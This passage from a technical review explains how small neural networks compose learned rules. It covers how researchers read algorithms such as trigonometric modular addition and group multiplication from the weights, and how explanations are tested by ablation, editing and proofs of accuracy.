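- 4 subtracts 8

For 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols, the training answers follow from applying the two operations in turn. For (3, 4), the experimenters replaced the correct answer, x − 10, with x − 6, and they left (4, 3) out of the training data. When tested on (4, 3), a network that composes the operations should answer x − 10, while one that ignores the order of the symbols should answer x − 6.

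The transformers had two to six layers and were trained on 900,000 sequences. Judging by the layer widths, each layer had about 1.3 million weights. Networks that started with small weights gave the compositional answer, while those that started with larger weights gave the symmetric one. When the starting weights were larger still, deep networks did poorly even on new examples of the 15 pairs they had trained on. Higher learning rates and stronger weight decay also favoured composition, within limits.

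The two solutions used attention differently. In the symmetric solution, the first layer merged the two operation symbols, so that (3, 4) and (4, 3) were represented alike, and the second layer combined the merged pair with the number. In the compositional solution, the first layer combined the number with each symbol separately, and the second layer combined the results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small weights favour the solution with less to learn, because they have to grow during training. The compositional solution needs only four operations, while the symmetric one needs a separate mapping for each of the ten unordered pairs.

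Both answers extend a real regularity in the training set. The symmetric answer does so because order makes no difference for any other training pair, and it conflicts with the compositional answer only because the entry for (3, 4) is deliberately wrong. The network's output for the withheld pair shows which regularity it used. This does not test synergy, because the compositional answer is a sum of one number per symbol. As with the ReLU networks of Lippl and Stachenfeld, though, starting weights alone can determine whether the same architecture composes or memorises. A single training run that fails on held-out combinations is therefore weak evidence about what an architecture can learn.

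### A test built to exclude interpolation

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tests the common suspicion that networks answer new inputs by interpolation, which here means copying the answers of similar training inputs. It uses a task where copying from similar inputs gives the wrong answer. A row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s (three-way XOR). Three cells can form eight patterns, and training gave no feedback on the output wherever one chosen pattern occurred.

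Changing any one cell in a pattern reverses the output, so the three patterns that differ from the hidden one in one cell have the opposite answer, the three that differ in two cells have the same answer, and the one that differs in all three has the opposite answer. If patterns that differ in one, two and three cells vote with weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃, the correct answer receives 3w₂ and the wrong one 3w₁ + w₃, so the correct answer can never win. Gray proves that several standard methods based on similarity, including nearest neighbours, score 0% on the hidden pattern for this reason.

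A two-layer transformer with about 74,000 parameters, again calculated from its layer sizes, recovered the hidden output in 47 of 60 runs. The best runs reached 100%. With 50 passes through the data instead of 220, only 8 of 80 runs succeeded.

Seven patterns can't determine the eighth, because the hidden output could be 0 or 1 without contradicting any of them. The transformer had further evidence because it predicted several steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next, so a wrong value in a hidden cell at one step causes errors in visible cells at the next. Gray calculated that two steps determine all the hidden outputs, with about 31 equations for 12.5 unknowns, while one step determines none. In another version, with eight of 32 patterns hidden, accuracy was 96.7% with the later steps. Without them it was 63.1%, about what the balance of 0s and 1s among the hidden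 outputs would give.

The paper's title is therefore somewhat too strong, because the training data contained the hidden output indirectly, much as a chain of pairs gives an ingredient's type without a direct comparison. The experiment does rule out interpolation between the input patterns as the explanation, and it shows that gradient descent can combine indirect evidence to fill in a missing entry of an XOR table.

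### When an unseen combination is not really new

A combination that is absent from training can still have the same effect as one the network has seen. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained networks of about half a million parameters to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters. The functions include sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels and returning the most frequent letter. If the most frequent letter is a vowel, the last two functions give the same result in either order, so a network that has learned the overall effect of one order can already produce the answer for the other. Pruthi and colleagues call such sequences composition equivalent.

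To remove the equivalences, the experimenters used six random substitutions, each of which replaces every letter with another according to a fixed table. No two sequences then had the same overall effect. Networks trained only on final outputs scored 0% on unseen sequences of every length from two to six functions. When the experimenters added a seventh function that does nothing, the score rose to nearly 100%. Many "unseen" sequences now differed from training sequences only in the position of the idle function.

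With the sorting, vowel and other string functions, the experimenters varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. Accuracy was 0.4% when none did, 10% when half did and 78% when all did. These figures depend on a very loose definition of equivalence, which requires two sequences' outputs to match on at least 1% of inputs. When no test sequence had an equivalent in training, accuracy rose to 28% with a threshold of 50% and to 84% with a threshold of 95%. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the higher scores to weaker equivalences that the stricter thresholds miss. That is plausible, but a sequence that matches a training sequence on half its inputs still needs correct answers for the other half, so the letter substitutions are cleaner evidence.

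In the same experiments, Pruthi and colleagues tested the networks with altered frequencies of each function at each position, so that a function that often came first in training might rarely do so in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as the test frequencies moved further from the training frequencies. It fell even for networks that had learned to write out every intermediate result, which otherwise handled unseen sequences of the training length almost perfectly. With the string functions, these networks sometimes gave a correct final answer after incorrect intermediate steps, so checking only the final answer would have missed the shortcut.

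These results make the success of Zhang and colleagues' networks less surprising. Their operations were all additions and subtractions, so an unseen pair required little new computation. To combine two random substitutions, a network has to look up one table and then the other.

### The pattern-matching objection

Critics can still object that a network may succeed on held-out combinations without composing anything. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a transformer to translate English into Japanese. Phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects in training ("the pen on the table") but described indirect objects in the test. The whole network translated 47.0% of the test sentences correctly. By switching off some of its weights, they found a subnetwork that translated 91.4% correctly.

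Kumon and Yanaka then erased information about sentence structure from the subnetwork's internal values. The subnetwork relied partly on this information, but it also used a method that did not need it, which they regard as non-compositional. The high score calls for some caution, because they had chosen which weights to switch off using other sentences of the withheld kind. Even so, a correct translation does not show that the network used sentence structure to produce it.

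Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) state the objection precisely in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. They call two input fragments functionally equivalent if, in the training data, both occur in at least k of the same contexts and swapping one for the other never changes the answer. Pattern matching means replacing fragments with equivalent ones until a new input turns into a training input. The training set's coverage is the set of inputs that can be converted this way.

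The study's main task combines three symbols. A random table turns the first two into a hidden intermediate symbol, and a second random table combines this with the third. With 50 possible symbols and 10,000 training examples, GPT-2 models learned test inputs faster when more contexts supported the necessary swaps. On inputs outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, 2%, for all 50,000 passes through the data. The networks had 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so they were far from tiny. But the 2% accuracy doesn't show a weakness in them, because those inputs needed table entries that never occurred in training and, as with saffron, no procedure could have done better.

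The ingredients show more clearly where pattern matching and a rule give different results. Suppose the training set consists of the 39 pairs that contain salt. The hidden-type rule then gives all the other 741 answers, while pattern matching gives none. Pattern matching can treat sugar and pepper as interchangeable because neither reacts with salt, but swapping them in a salt pair only gives another salt pair. To get further, a network must use a property of the rule itself, namely that two ingredients that both differ in type from a third have the same type. Chang and colleagues treat the use of such properties as a separate mechanism from pattern matching.

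With 600 of the 780 pairs in the training set, pattern matching and applying the rule may be the same procedure. Two ingredients of the same type have 38 possible partners in common, and on average about 22 of these appear with both in training. Pattern matching can then sort all 40 ingredients into two classes whose members behave alike, and it needs only one answer for each combination of classes. The classes are the hidden types, g, and the answers form the table F.

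Measurements inside the GPT-2 models fit this reply. Pairs of symbols that led to the same intermediate symbol had similar internal values that formed clusters, and the clusters were tighter where the training data contained more evidence. Further tests showed that the answers depended on these clusters. The networks had effectively computed the intermediate symbol, although they were never shown it.

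But the reply does not hold for every task. In a variant where the second symbol also directly affects the final step, two fragments with the same intermediate symbol are interchangeable only if they also share the second symbol. After 36,000 passes through nearly all possible examples, a network reached 96% accuracy, but its internal values formed a separate cluster for each combination of intermediate symbol and second symbol. It had learned a much longer list of cases than the rule requires, which its high test score did not show.

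### Exact shortcuts

Some alternative procedures make no errors within a given input length. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state according to a table. Parity needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and each 1 switches between them. A transformer with a few layers can't carry out a separate step for each of a thousand symbols in one pass. At least two faster procedures are also exact.

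One shortcut is to count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd. A second shortcut works for any automaton. Each symbol changes the state in a known way, and two successive changes can be merged into one. Merging neighbours in pairs reduces 1,024 changes to 512, then 256, and after ten rounds to a single change, which has exactly the same effect as the original 1,024 steps.

Zhang and colleagues cite *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, a 2022 paper by Liu, Ash and colleagues, as evidence that shallow transformers learn shortcuts and then generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs. "Shortcut" has a slightly different meaning in the 2022 paper, since the procedure may be correct on every input up to some length and fail only on longer ones.

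The 30-neuron parity network described earlier, for example, is right on all of the roughly two billion inputs of up to 30 digits. If the same weights received a longer input with more than 30 ones, the output would keep falling below zero and the network would always answer "even", so a test with longer inputs would expose the limit. Up to 30 digits, though, the network gives the same answer to every input as one that updates the parity digit by digit, so telling them apart requires examining their weights or internal values.

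## Reading a rule from the weights: modular addition

Researchers have worked out a network's method from its weights most thoroughly for addition modulo p. Networks trained on this task by gradient descent often learn to represent numbers as angles and add them using trigonometry.

### Adding with angles

The numbers 0 to p − 1 can sit at equal distances around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 360°/p. Adding b means turning by a further wb. A total of p or more wraps around the circle and lands on (a + b) mod p.

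The network's embedding holds the two coordinates of each point, cos(wa) and sin(wa). The product formulas of trigonometry turn the coordinates of a and b into those of their sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Each possible answer c then gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then 0 or a full turn. This last step is a weighted sum with fixed weights cos(wc) and sin(wc), so an ordinary output layer can compute it.

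Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The number 3 lies at 154.3°, with coordinates (−0.901, 0.434), and 5 lies at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.223, −0.975). The product formulas give

cos: (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62

sin: (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.78

which is the point at 51.4°, where the number 1 lies. The scores agree:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
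| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

This is a compositional rule in the sense defined earlier. g gives each number its coordinates, and F consists of the product formulas and the scoring step, which treat all numbers alike. The products also create the synergy, since no sum of a term that depends only on a and a term that depends only on b can replace them.

### Why networks use several frequencies

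With p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score cos(360°/113) = 0.9985, a margin of only 0.0015.

Consecutive numbers can be more than one step apart on the circle. If w = k × 360°/p, they are k steps apart, and k is called the frequency. Changing k doesn't widen the margin when p is prime, because the numbers still occupy the same 113 points, only in a different order. With frequency 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 lies 8 × 14 = 112 steps from the correct one, which is one step short of a full circle, so it scores 0.998.

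But different frequencies have different near misses. With frequency 35, the answer that is off by 8 scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. If a network adds the scores for frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, which are off by 16, score 2.59, leaving a margin of 2.41.

A network with one frequency could also widen its margin by multiplying all its scores by a large number. To reach a margin of 10, it would have to multiply them by about 6,500, while the five frequencies together need a factor of about 4. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it favors using several frequencies.

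### Evidence from a trained network

Nanda and colleagues found this method in the weights of their transformer, which had about 226,000 parameters and used those five frequencies. They had not designed the network to work this way.

The researchers first looked for waves in the embedding. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves and gives the strength of each frequency. A list of 113 numbers has 56 different frequencies, but only six were noticeably present in the embedding. Later parts of the network used five of those six.

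The network must also multiply, which neither a weighted sum nor ReLU does directly. Attention can, because it multiplies a value by a share. The transformer had four attention heads, which work side by side. In each, the share given to the first number was about one half, plus a wave in a, minus the same wave in b. In two of the heads, the values were mainly waves of that same frequency, so the result contained the products of waves that the formulas require. The other two heads mostly made the waves from the embedding larger.

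After attention come 512 ReLU neurons. For 433 of them, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. The weights from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues then checked what each pattern picks up from the neurons. For the cosine of frequency 14, it was mainly

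44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The product formula requires two coefficients of the same size with opposite signs, and these come close.

The experimenters used ablations to test whether the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. Removing the ten patterns from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

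These findings also made it possible to follow the method through training. Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the five frequencies in the scores. It shows how well the trigonometric method works on its own.
- **Excluded loss** removes the five frequencies and measures the loss on the training pairs. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the waves.

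The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 steps. From then until about step 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. This gradual change precedes grokking. A practical drawback of the two measures is that the researchers could calculate them only after examining the finished network to find which frequencies matter.

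Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks. Nanda and colleagues conclude that all the networks they trained with weight decay use some version of this method if they generalised. Five cosines explain 95% of the variation in the main network's scores, but in a network trained on 80% of the pairs, the two frequencies they identified explain only 64%, although that network also answered more than 99.95% of test pairs correctly. Its weights probably contain something that the description leaves out.

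### The same idea with 3,216 parameters

Pearce and colleagues studied a much smaller network that adds modulo 67 by a closely related method. It has 24 neurons and no attention. Each neuron has one input weight and one output weight per number, which makes 24 × 67 × 2 = 3,216 parameters. The network adds the 24 input weights for a to the 24 for b, applies ReLU, and compares the result with the output weights for each answer. A table of all the sums, counting a + b and b + a once, would take about 13,800 bits, more than the 11,600 that 3,216 parameters would hold at the highest storage density reported earlier.

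To find out how this network works, Pearce and colleagues trained an even simpler one. They fixed the embedding as a circle and trained only five neurons, each with two input weights and two output weights, for a total of 20 parameters. The network got every sum right. The neurons' input directions are evenly spaced around the circle, and from each neuron to the next one around the circle, the output direction rotates twice as far as the input direction.

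The network needs the doubling because it adds the points for a and b, and the sum of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, at the angle w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite. Squaring a wave doubles its angle, since cos²(t) = ½ + ½ cos(2t), and the constant ½ cancels across the five evenly spaced neurons. Pearce and colleagues prove that the construction is exact if the neurons square their input. ReLU only approximates this, and *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*, a note that accompanied the study, explains that the larger network makes up for the small error by combining several frequencies.

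When Pearce and colleagues grouped the 3,216-parameter network's neurons by frequency, they found the same evenly spaced directions. In the run they describe, the frequencies were 4, 5, 7 and 26.

However, training those 3,216 weights directly did not produce a network that generalises, even with weight decay. The network generalised only when at least one of its two weight matrices was trained as a product of two matrices, which the experimenters multiplied together afterwards. So 3,216 parameters are enough for the method, but in these experiments gradient descent found it only with additional parameters. Pearce and colleagues suggest that weight decay has the wrong effect on the multiplied-out matrices, because the general solution needs large weights there.

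### Clock and Pizza

Two networks can both place the numbers on a circle and answer every pair correctly, but calculate the answers differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. They call the method with the product formulas the Clock. Some of their networks used a different method, which they call the Pizza because it works with points inside the circle.

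The Pizza method starts from the midpoint between the points for a and b. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.27), which lies at 205.7°, the average of 154.3° and 257.1°. Doubling this angle gives 411.4°, which is the same direction as 51.4°, so the answer is again 1. The network can approximately double the angle using absolute values, because |cos(t)| − |sin(t)| is close to cos(2t). Each absolute value needs only two ReLU neurons, while the Clock needs multiplication.

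The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre of the circle, although the sums are 8 and 10. The closer two numbers are to being opposite, the shorter the distance from the centre to their midpoint, and the weaker the signal. The score for c is therefore

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

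The first factor is close to 0 when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. Numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another, so a network can still get every pair right by using several circles.

Zhong and colleagues used two main tests to tell the methods apart. The first compares gradients. In the Pizza, only the sum of the two points matters, so moving either point by the same amount has the same effect on the scores. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The second test, called distance irrelevance, measures how much the score of the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, compared with its variation over all pairs. A low value means the score depends mainly on the difference, as in the Pizza.

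| Measurement | Network with fixed attention (Pizza) | Network with ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two gradients | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The gradient result for the first network is expected, because fixed attention forces the network to add the two points. That result rules out the Clock but doesn't establish the Pizza. Better evidence for the Pizza is that its formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores when the experimenters kept one circle at a time. The Clock formula still explained 75%, so a wrong formula can fit well when it shares most of its terms with the right one.

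By this standard, Pearce and colleagues' network is also closer to the Pizza than to the Clock. It adds the two points before applying ReLU, and the score in their exact construction contains cos²(w(a − b)/2), which is also zero for opposite numbers.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the attention a network could use. Networks tended towards the Pizza when they could use little attention and towards the Clock when they could use more, and the change was fairly sharp. In wider networks, it occurred at a higher level of attention. Some networks in between may use one method for some circles and the other for the rest.

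Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that got every validation pair right had embeddings that met a strict criterion for being circular. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. In other networks, the embeddings of the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

Three of the six circles in the Pizza network's embedding contributed little to its answers, and on their own gave only 16.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles helped with opposite pairs early in training and then lost that role. A regular pattern in the weights can therefore be a remnant of earlier training, and an ablation is needed to test whether the network still uses it.

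### Rearrangements: matrices or cosets

Researchers have also disagreed about the same kind of network, in a dispute over a related task. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and the task is to combine two of these rearrangements and name the single one that has the same effect. Unlike in addition, the order matters. The 120 rearrangements, with this rule for combining them, form what mathematicians call a group, named S₅. The numbers modulo p form another group under addition.

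Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, propose that networks replace each element with a matrix, chosen so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation. The method has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into their matrices.
2. The neurons multiply the two matrices, which gives the matrix for the combination of a and b.
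3. For each possible answer c, the output layer multiplies this by the matrix that undoes c, and the score is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal.

If c is correct, step 3 gives the identity matrix, and no other matrix in the representation has a larger diagonal sum. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations and the diagonal sum is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the trigonometric method is a special case of this method.

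Chughtai and colleagues found two representations in their main network for S₅, which had one layer of neurons. One gives +1 to rearrangements made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The second uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Using only this part of the scores lowered the test loss by 70%, and removing the remaining 15% made no difference. The network learned the even–odd representation around step 250 and the 4 × 4 matrices only around step 50,000.

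In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined one-hidden-layer networks on the same task and on rearrangements of six objects. They concluded that the networks use subgroups, which are smaller groups within the full group. A subgroup divides the full group into equal-sized parts called cosets. One way to divide S₅ is by where the object in place 1 ends up, which gives five cosets of 24 rearrangements each. If the first rearrangement moves that object to place 3, and the second moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, then the combination moves it from place 1 to place 5. A network that encodes enough facts of this kind can identify the result without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues report that their tests confirmed this account, and write that the paper by Chughtai and colleagues "alleges to find a different algorithm".

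The two accounts are hard to tell apart partly for a mathematical reason. Each entry of the 4 × 4 matrices is a weighted sum of the 25 facts of the form "the object in place i goes to place j", and the 16 entries and a constant determine all 25 facts. The even and odd rearrangements also form two cosets. Finding these representations in an embedding therefore fits both accounts equally well, and the disagreement is about what the neurons do with them.

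The test set cannot show which algorithm the network learned either. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which follows the set-up of Stander and colleagues, trains on 40% of the S₅ table and tests on the 8,640 held-out pairs. It argues that a network can generalise here only by learning the composition rule. Even if that is correct, the network could compute the rule using either matrix products or cosets.

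### Attempts at a common account

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, the claim that all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, from weak universality, the claim that they follow the same principles but differ in the details. Their results supported only the weak claim, because which representations the networks learned, how many they learned and in what order varied between runs.

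*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the different solutions to modular addition share one abstract method, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that a number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. To add 11 and 8 modulo 15, one can therefore add their remainders, (2, 1) and (2, 3), separately. Reducing the sums modulo 3 and 5 gives (1, 4), and the only number from 0 to 14 with these remainders is 4.

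A prime such as 113 can't be split up in this way, but the waves can split it approximately. With frequency 14, the wave repeats every 113/14 = 8.07 numbers, so a number's position in the wave roughly gives its remainder after division by 8. Numbers with nearly the same angle form what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset, and they report that each neuron is active only on such a set. Several frequencies together determine the answer. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of p in networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer, and their experiments matched this prediction. Some earlier networks without attention had used every available frequency.

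This account describes what each frequency contributes to the answer. Within one frequency, networks can still differ in whether they multiply waves or take absolute values, and the gradient test detects this difference. Both papers can therefore be right, and whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description is. In 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a unified account for groups in general and supported it with proofs about the networks' accuracy.

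### Do the networks know that order doesn't matter?

Someone who understands addition knows facts that apply to all sums, such as that a + b equals b + a and that adding 0 changes nothing. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, looked for signs of such facts in networks trained on modular addition, rearrangements, and the rotations and reflections of polygons. They call their networks small, but the transformers used for their main results had four layers with 1,000 numbers per position, which would mean nearly 50 million parameters with the usual layer sizes.

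To test whether a network learns that input order doesn't matter (commutativity), the experimenters compared how often it gave the same answer to a + b and b + a with how often it gave the same answer to two other sums of equal value. During training on addition modulo 100, agreement on swapped pairs rose earlier than agreement on the other pairs. The network's internal values were also more alike for swapped pairs. In a harder test, the experimenters removed one number from training. The network could not learn the right sums for that number, but it could still give a + b and b + a the same answer. The two answers matched more often than the 1% expected from independent guesses, though agreement never recovered from its early drop.

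Kvinge and colleagues consider each of these results weak evidence and conclude that the networks have some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one. A transformer also has an advantage here because it uses the same embedding for a number in either position.

They found no sign that the networks treat the identity element (0 in addition) as special. Accuracy on sums with 0 followed overall accuracy. We would expect this from the trigonometric method, because 0 is the point at angle 0 and the product formulas handle it like any other number. Networks also failed to answer g + 0 = g for a number g that was missing from training. This is little evidence about whether they learned the rule, because a network with separate weights for inputs and outputs has no training example from which to learn what g stands for, as with the new ingredient saffron.

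Results varied most for subgroups. Kvinge and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal values, to tell whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup. The probes generally did much better on real subgroups than on random sets of the same size, although the training data did not label subgroups. But in some accurate networks they did little better than guessing. On S₅, the probes could not detect the subgroup of even rearrangements in transformers that had converged after 20 to 50 passes through the data, but could in those that took more than 100.

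### What the weights add to a held-out test

Researchers can check a network's answer for every pair in modular addition without looking at its weights, but the weights can show whether it uses one method or several. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, researchers deliberately made some of the training answers in modular arithmetic wrong. A network could memorise these wrong answers and still get 100% of the held-out pairs right, so the held-out score alone would suggest that it had learned only the rule. By examining the neurons, the researchers could identify those that stored the memorised answers and remove them.

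Failing to find a pattern in the weights is much weaker evidence. Networks also learn multiplication modulo a prime, but the usual Fourier transform shows nearly all frequencies in their weights, which suggested a different and less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of transform. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
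|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Modulo 7, 4 equals 3⁴ and 5 equals 3⁵, so they can be multiplied by adding the exponents, 4 + 5 = 9. Exponents wrap around after 6, so 9 becomes 3, and the answer is 3³, which is 6 modulo 7. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 20 is 6 more than 14. When the numbers are arranged by exponent instead of by size, the weights again contain only a few frequencies, and the network adds the exponents as angles. A researcher who had arranged the numbers only by size could have mistaken this compact rule for a memorised table.

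Finding the right description takes a lot of work even for very simple networks. *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability* describes it as surprising that the five-neuron construction took so long to find, given that many people had worked on the problem for 18 months and the network has no superposition to complicate it. It expresses less confidence that such clear explanations will be possible for more complex tasks.

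## When an explanation of a tiny network is complete

Nanda and colleagues' explanation of how networks do modular addition fitted one accurate network much less closely than another. The poorly fitted network may use the same rule in a less tidy form, or it may also use another method that nobody has noticed.

Researchers have proposed three standards for when an explanation is complete. The mildest requires that someone who knows the explanation can correctly predict how editing the network's internal values will change its behaviour. A stricter standard requires a proof, based on the explanation, that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. ARC's standard requires an estimate of the accuracy, derived from the weights, that is as close to the truth as an estimate from test runs.

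### Editing a network and predicting the result

An edit is a stronger test than an ablation because the researcher has to predict a specific new outcome. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) reports such a test on a transformer that applies made-up functions. The transformer's layer sizes imply about 393,000 parameters in its attention matrices alone, far more than in a tiny network.

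Every prompt gives its own meanings to the letters. Here is an example:

A S B | A = red | B = blue | D = pink | B S D = pink blue pink

The question is "A S B". The last part of the prompt shows that S gives the colour of the second letter, then the first, then the second again, so the answer is "blue red blue". After training on 10,000 prompts, the network answered 94% of 2,000 new ones correctly. Some letters or functions in the new prompts had the same meaning as in a training prompt, but the whole combination was always new.

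Tang and colleagues traced the answers to a few attention heads that work in three steps:

1. In the worked example "B S D", the heads match each colour to the place of its letter. Pink belongs to D, the third symbol, and blue to B, the first. The pattern for S is therefore third, first, third.
2. In the question, they attach places to colours in the same way. Red is first and blue is third.
3. The network goes through the pattern and writes the colour with the matching place: blue, red, blue.

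This procedure works for any letters and colours because it handles positions separately from the symbols that fill them. Linear probes applied to the network's internal values could not identify which function a prompt defined. This is consistent with the explanation that the network follows a pattern of positions and does not need to store a meaning for S.

The experimenters needed two kinds of ablation to find the heads. With redundancy, several heads supply the same information and removing one changes nothing, so the experimenters removed all but one and checked what still worked. With synergy, a later step needs information from two heads together and keeping only one is useless, so they removed one and kept the rest.

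For the main test, Tang and colleagues swapped the places of A and B in the values that feed step 2 and froze the path that carries the pattern for S. If the explanation is right, the head that writes the answer should now attend to blue where it had attended to red. Its attention shifted as predicted, and random shuffles of the places had no such effect. The answers changed less, with accuracy falling from 94% to 76%. They attribute this smaller change to other heads that do similar work and that the edit did not control. The swap may also make no difference for some prompts, such as those with a function of only one letter.

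The explanation therefore describes one route to the answer, but there are others. It also leaves out the network's layers of neurons, which Tang and colleagues did not analyse. The circuit is narrow, since writing the question as "S A B" instead of "A S B" reduces accuracy to chance. But it is not an accident of one training run, because a second network, with more layers and functions of up to five letters, reached 96% accuracy with the same kinds of heads, although one head filled two of the roles.

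### Cutting out the part that adds

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, intervened more drastically by keeping one part of a network, discarding the rest and checking whether that part could still perform its function. Their two-layer transformer has about 283,000 parameters, again calculated from its layer sizes. It reads assignments such as c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, and must then compute an expression such as b + 19, modulo 59.

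The training data left out about 30% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. Certain variables also never appeared on one side of the plus sign. The network got 99.4% of the missing pairs right, and 99.6% of the questions with a variable on an unfamiliar side.

According to Exoo and colleagues, attention fetches the numbers and a layer of 512 neurons adds them:

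- In the first attention layer, each assigned number takes in the name of its variable, and the equals sign takes in the names that appear in the question.
- In the second, the equals sign collects the numbers whose variable names match.
- The neurons receive the sum of two vectors (lists of values), one for each number, and add the numbers with the waves familiar from other modular-addition networks.

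If this is right, the assignments and attention scores should be unnecessary once the two numbers are known. Passing the two vectors straight to the neurons for every possible pair gave the correct answer in all but two of 3,481 cases (99.94%). The values entering the neurons were also almost identical for 3 + 4 and for b + 4 with b = 3. The network thus uses a single adding module for both kinds of question. This is good evidence for a compositional rule, because the same F produces the answer whether a number is written out or assigned to a variable.

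The explanation also accounts for a temporary failure in training. Until about step 14,500, the network could not answer questions with b on the right, a position b had never occupied in the training data. The equals sign attended too weakly to b in the first layer, so it did not retrieve b's number in the second. Over the next 1,500 steps this attention grew, and accuracy rose with it. In another run, the same problem occurred with the variable k on the left.

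Interventions test only the parts and inputs the experimenter chose. Tang and colleagues' explanation correctly predicted where attention would go, but the test did not measure how much of the network's accuracy the explanation accounts for.

### Proving that a network is accurate

Under the proof standard, the researcher uses the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with 151 transformers that output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has 8,320 parameters, judging by the sizes of its matrices. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

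Each network has one attention head, which gives larger numbers a larger share of attention and copies the numbers it attends to. A number that is larger than another by 1 gets about 3.4 times as much attention, so for the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 still gets 53%. Copying is reliable for numbers from about 7 upwards, and all four numbers are smaller than that in only about 0.01% of inputs.

The simplest proof runs the network on every input, without using this explanation. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A proof can skip an input only if there is a reason why the results for other inputs already cover it, and such reasons come from understanding the network.

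One of the shorter proofs relies on attention and copying being separate operations, and on the order of the numbers hardly mattering, so it has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), assuming they come in the worst order. This takes about four million times fewer operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Another proof also uses the structure of the attention scores. A single pattern, which ranks the numbers by size regardless of which number comes last, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, so the proof can treat everything else as a small error.

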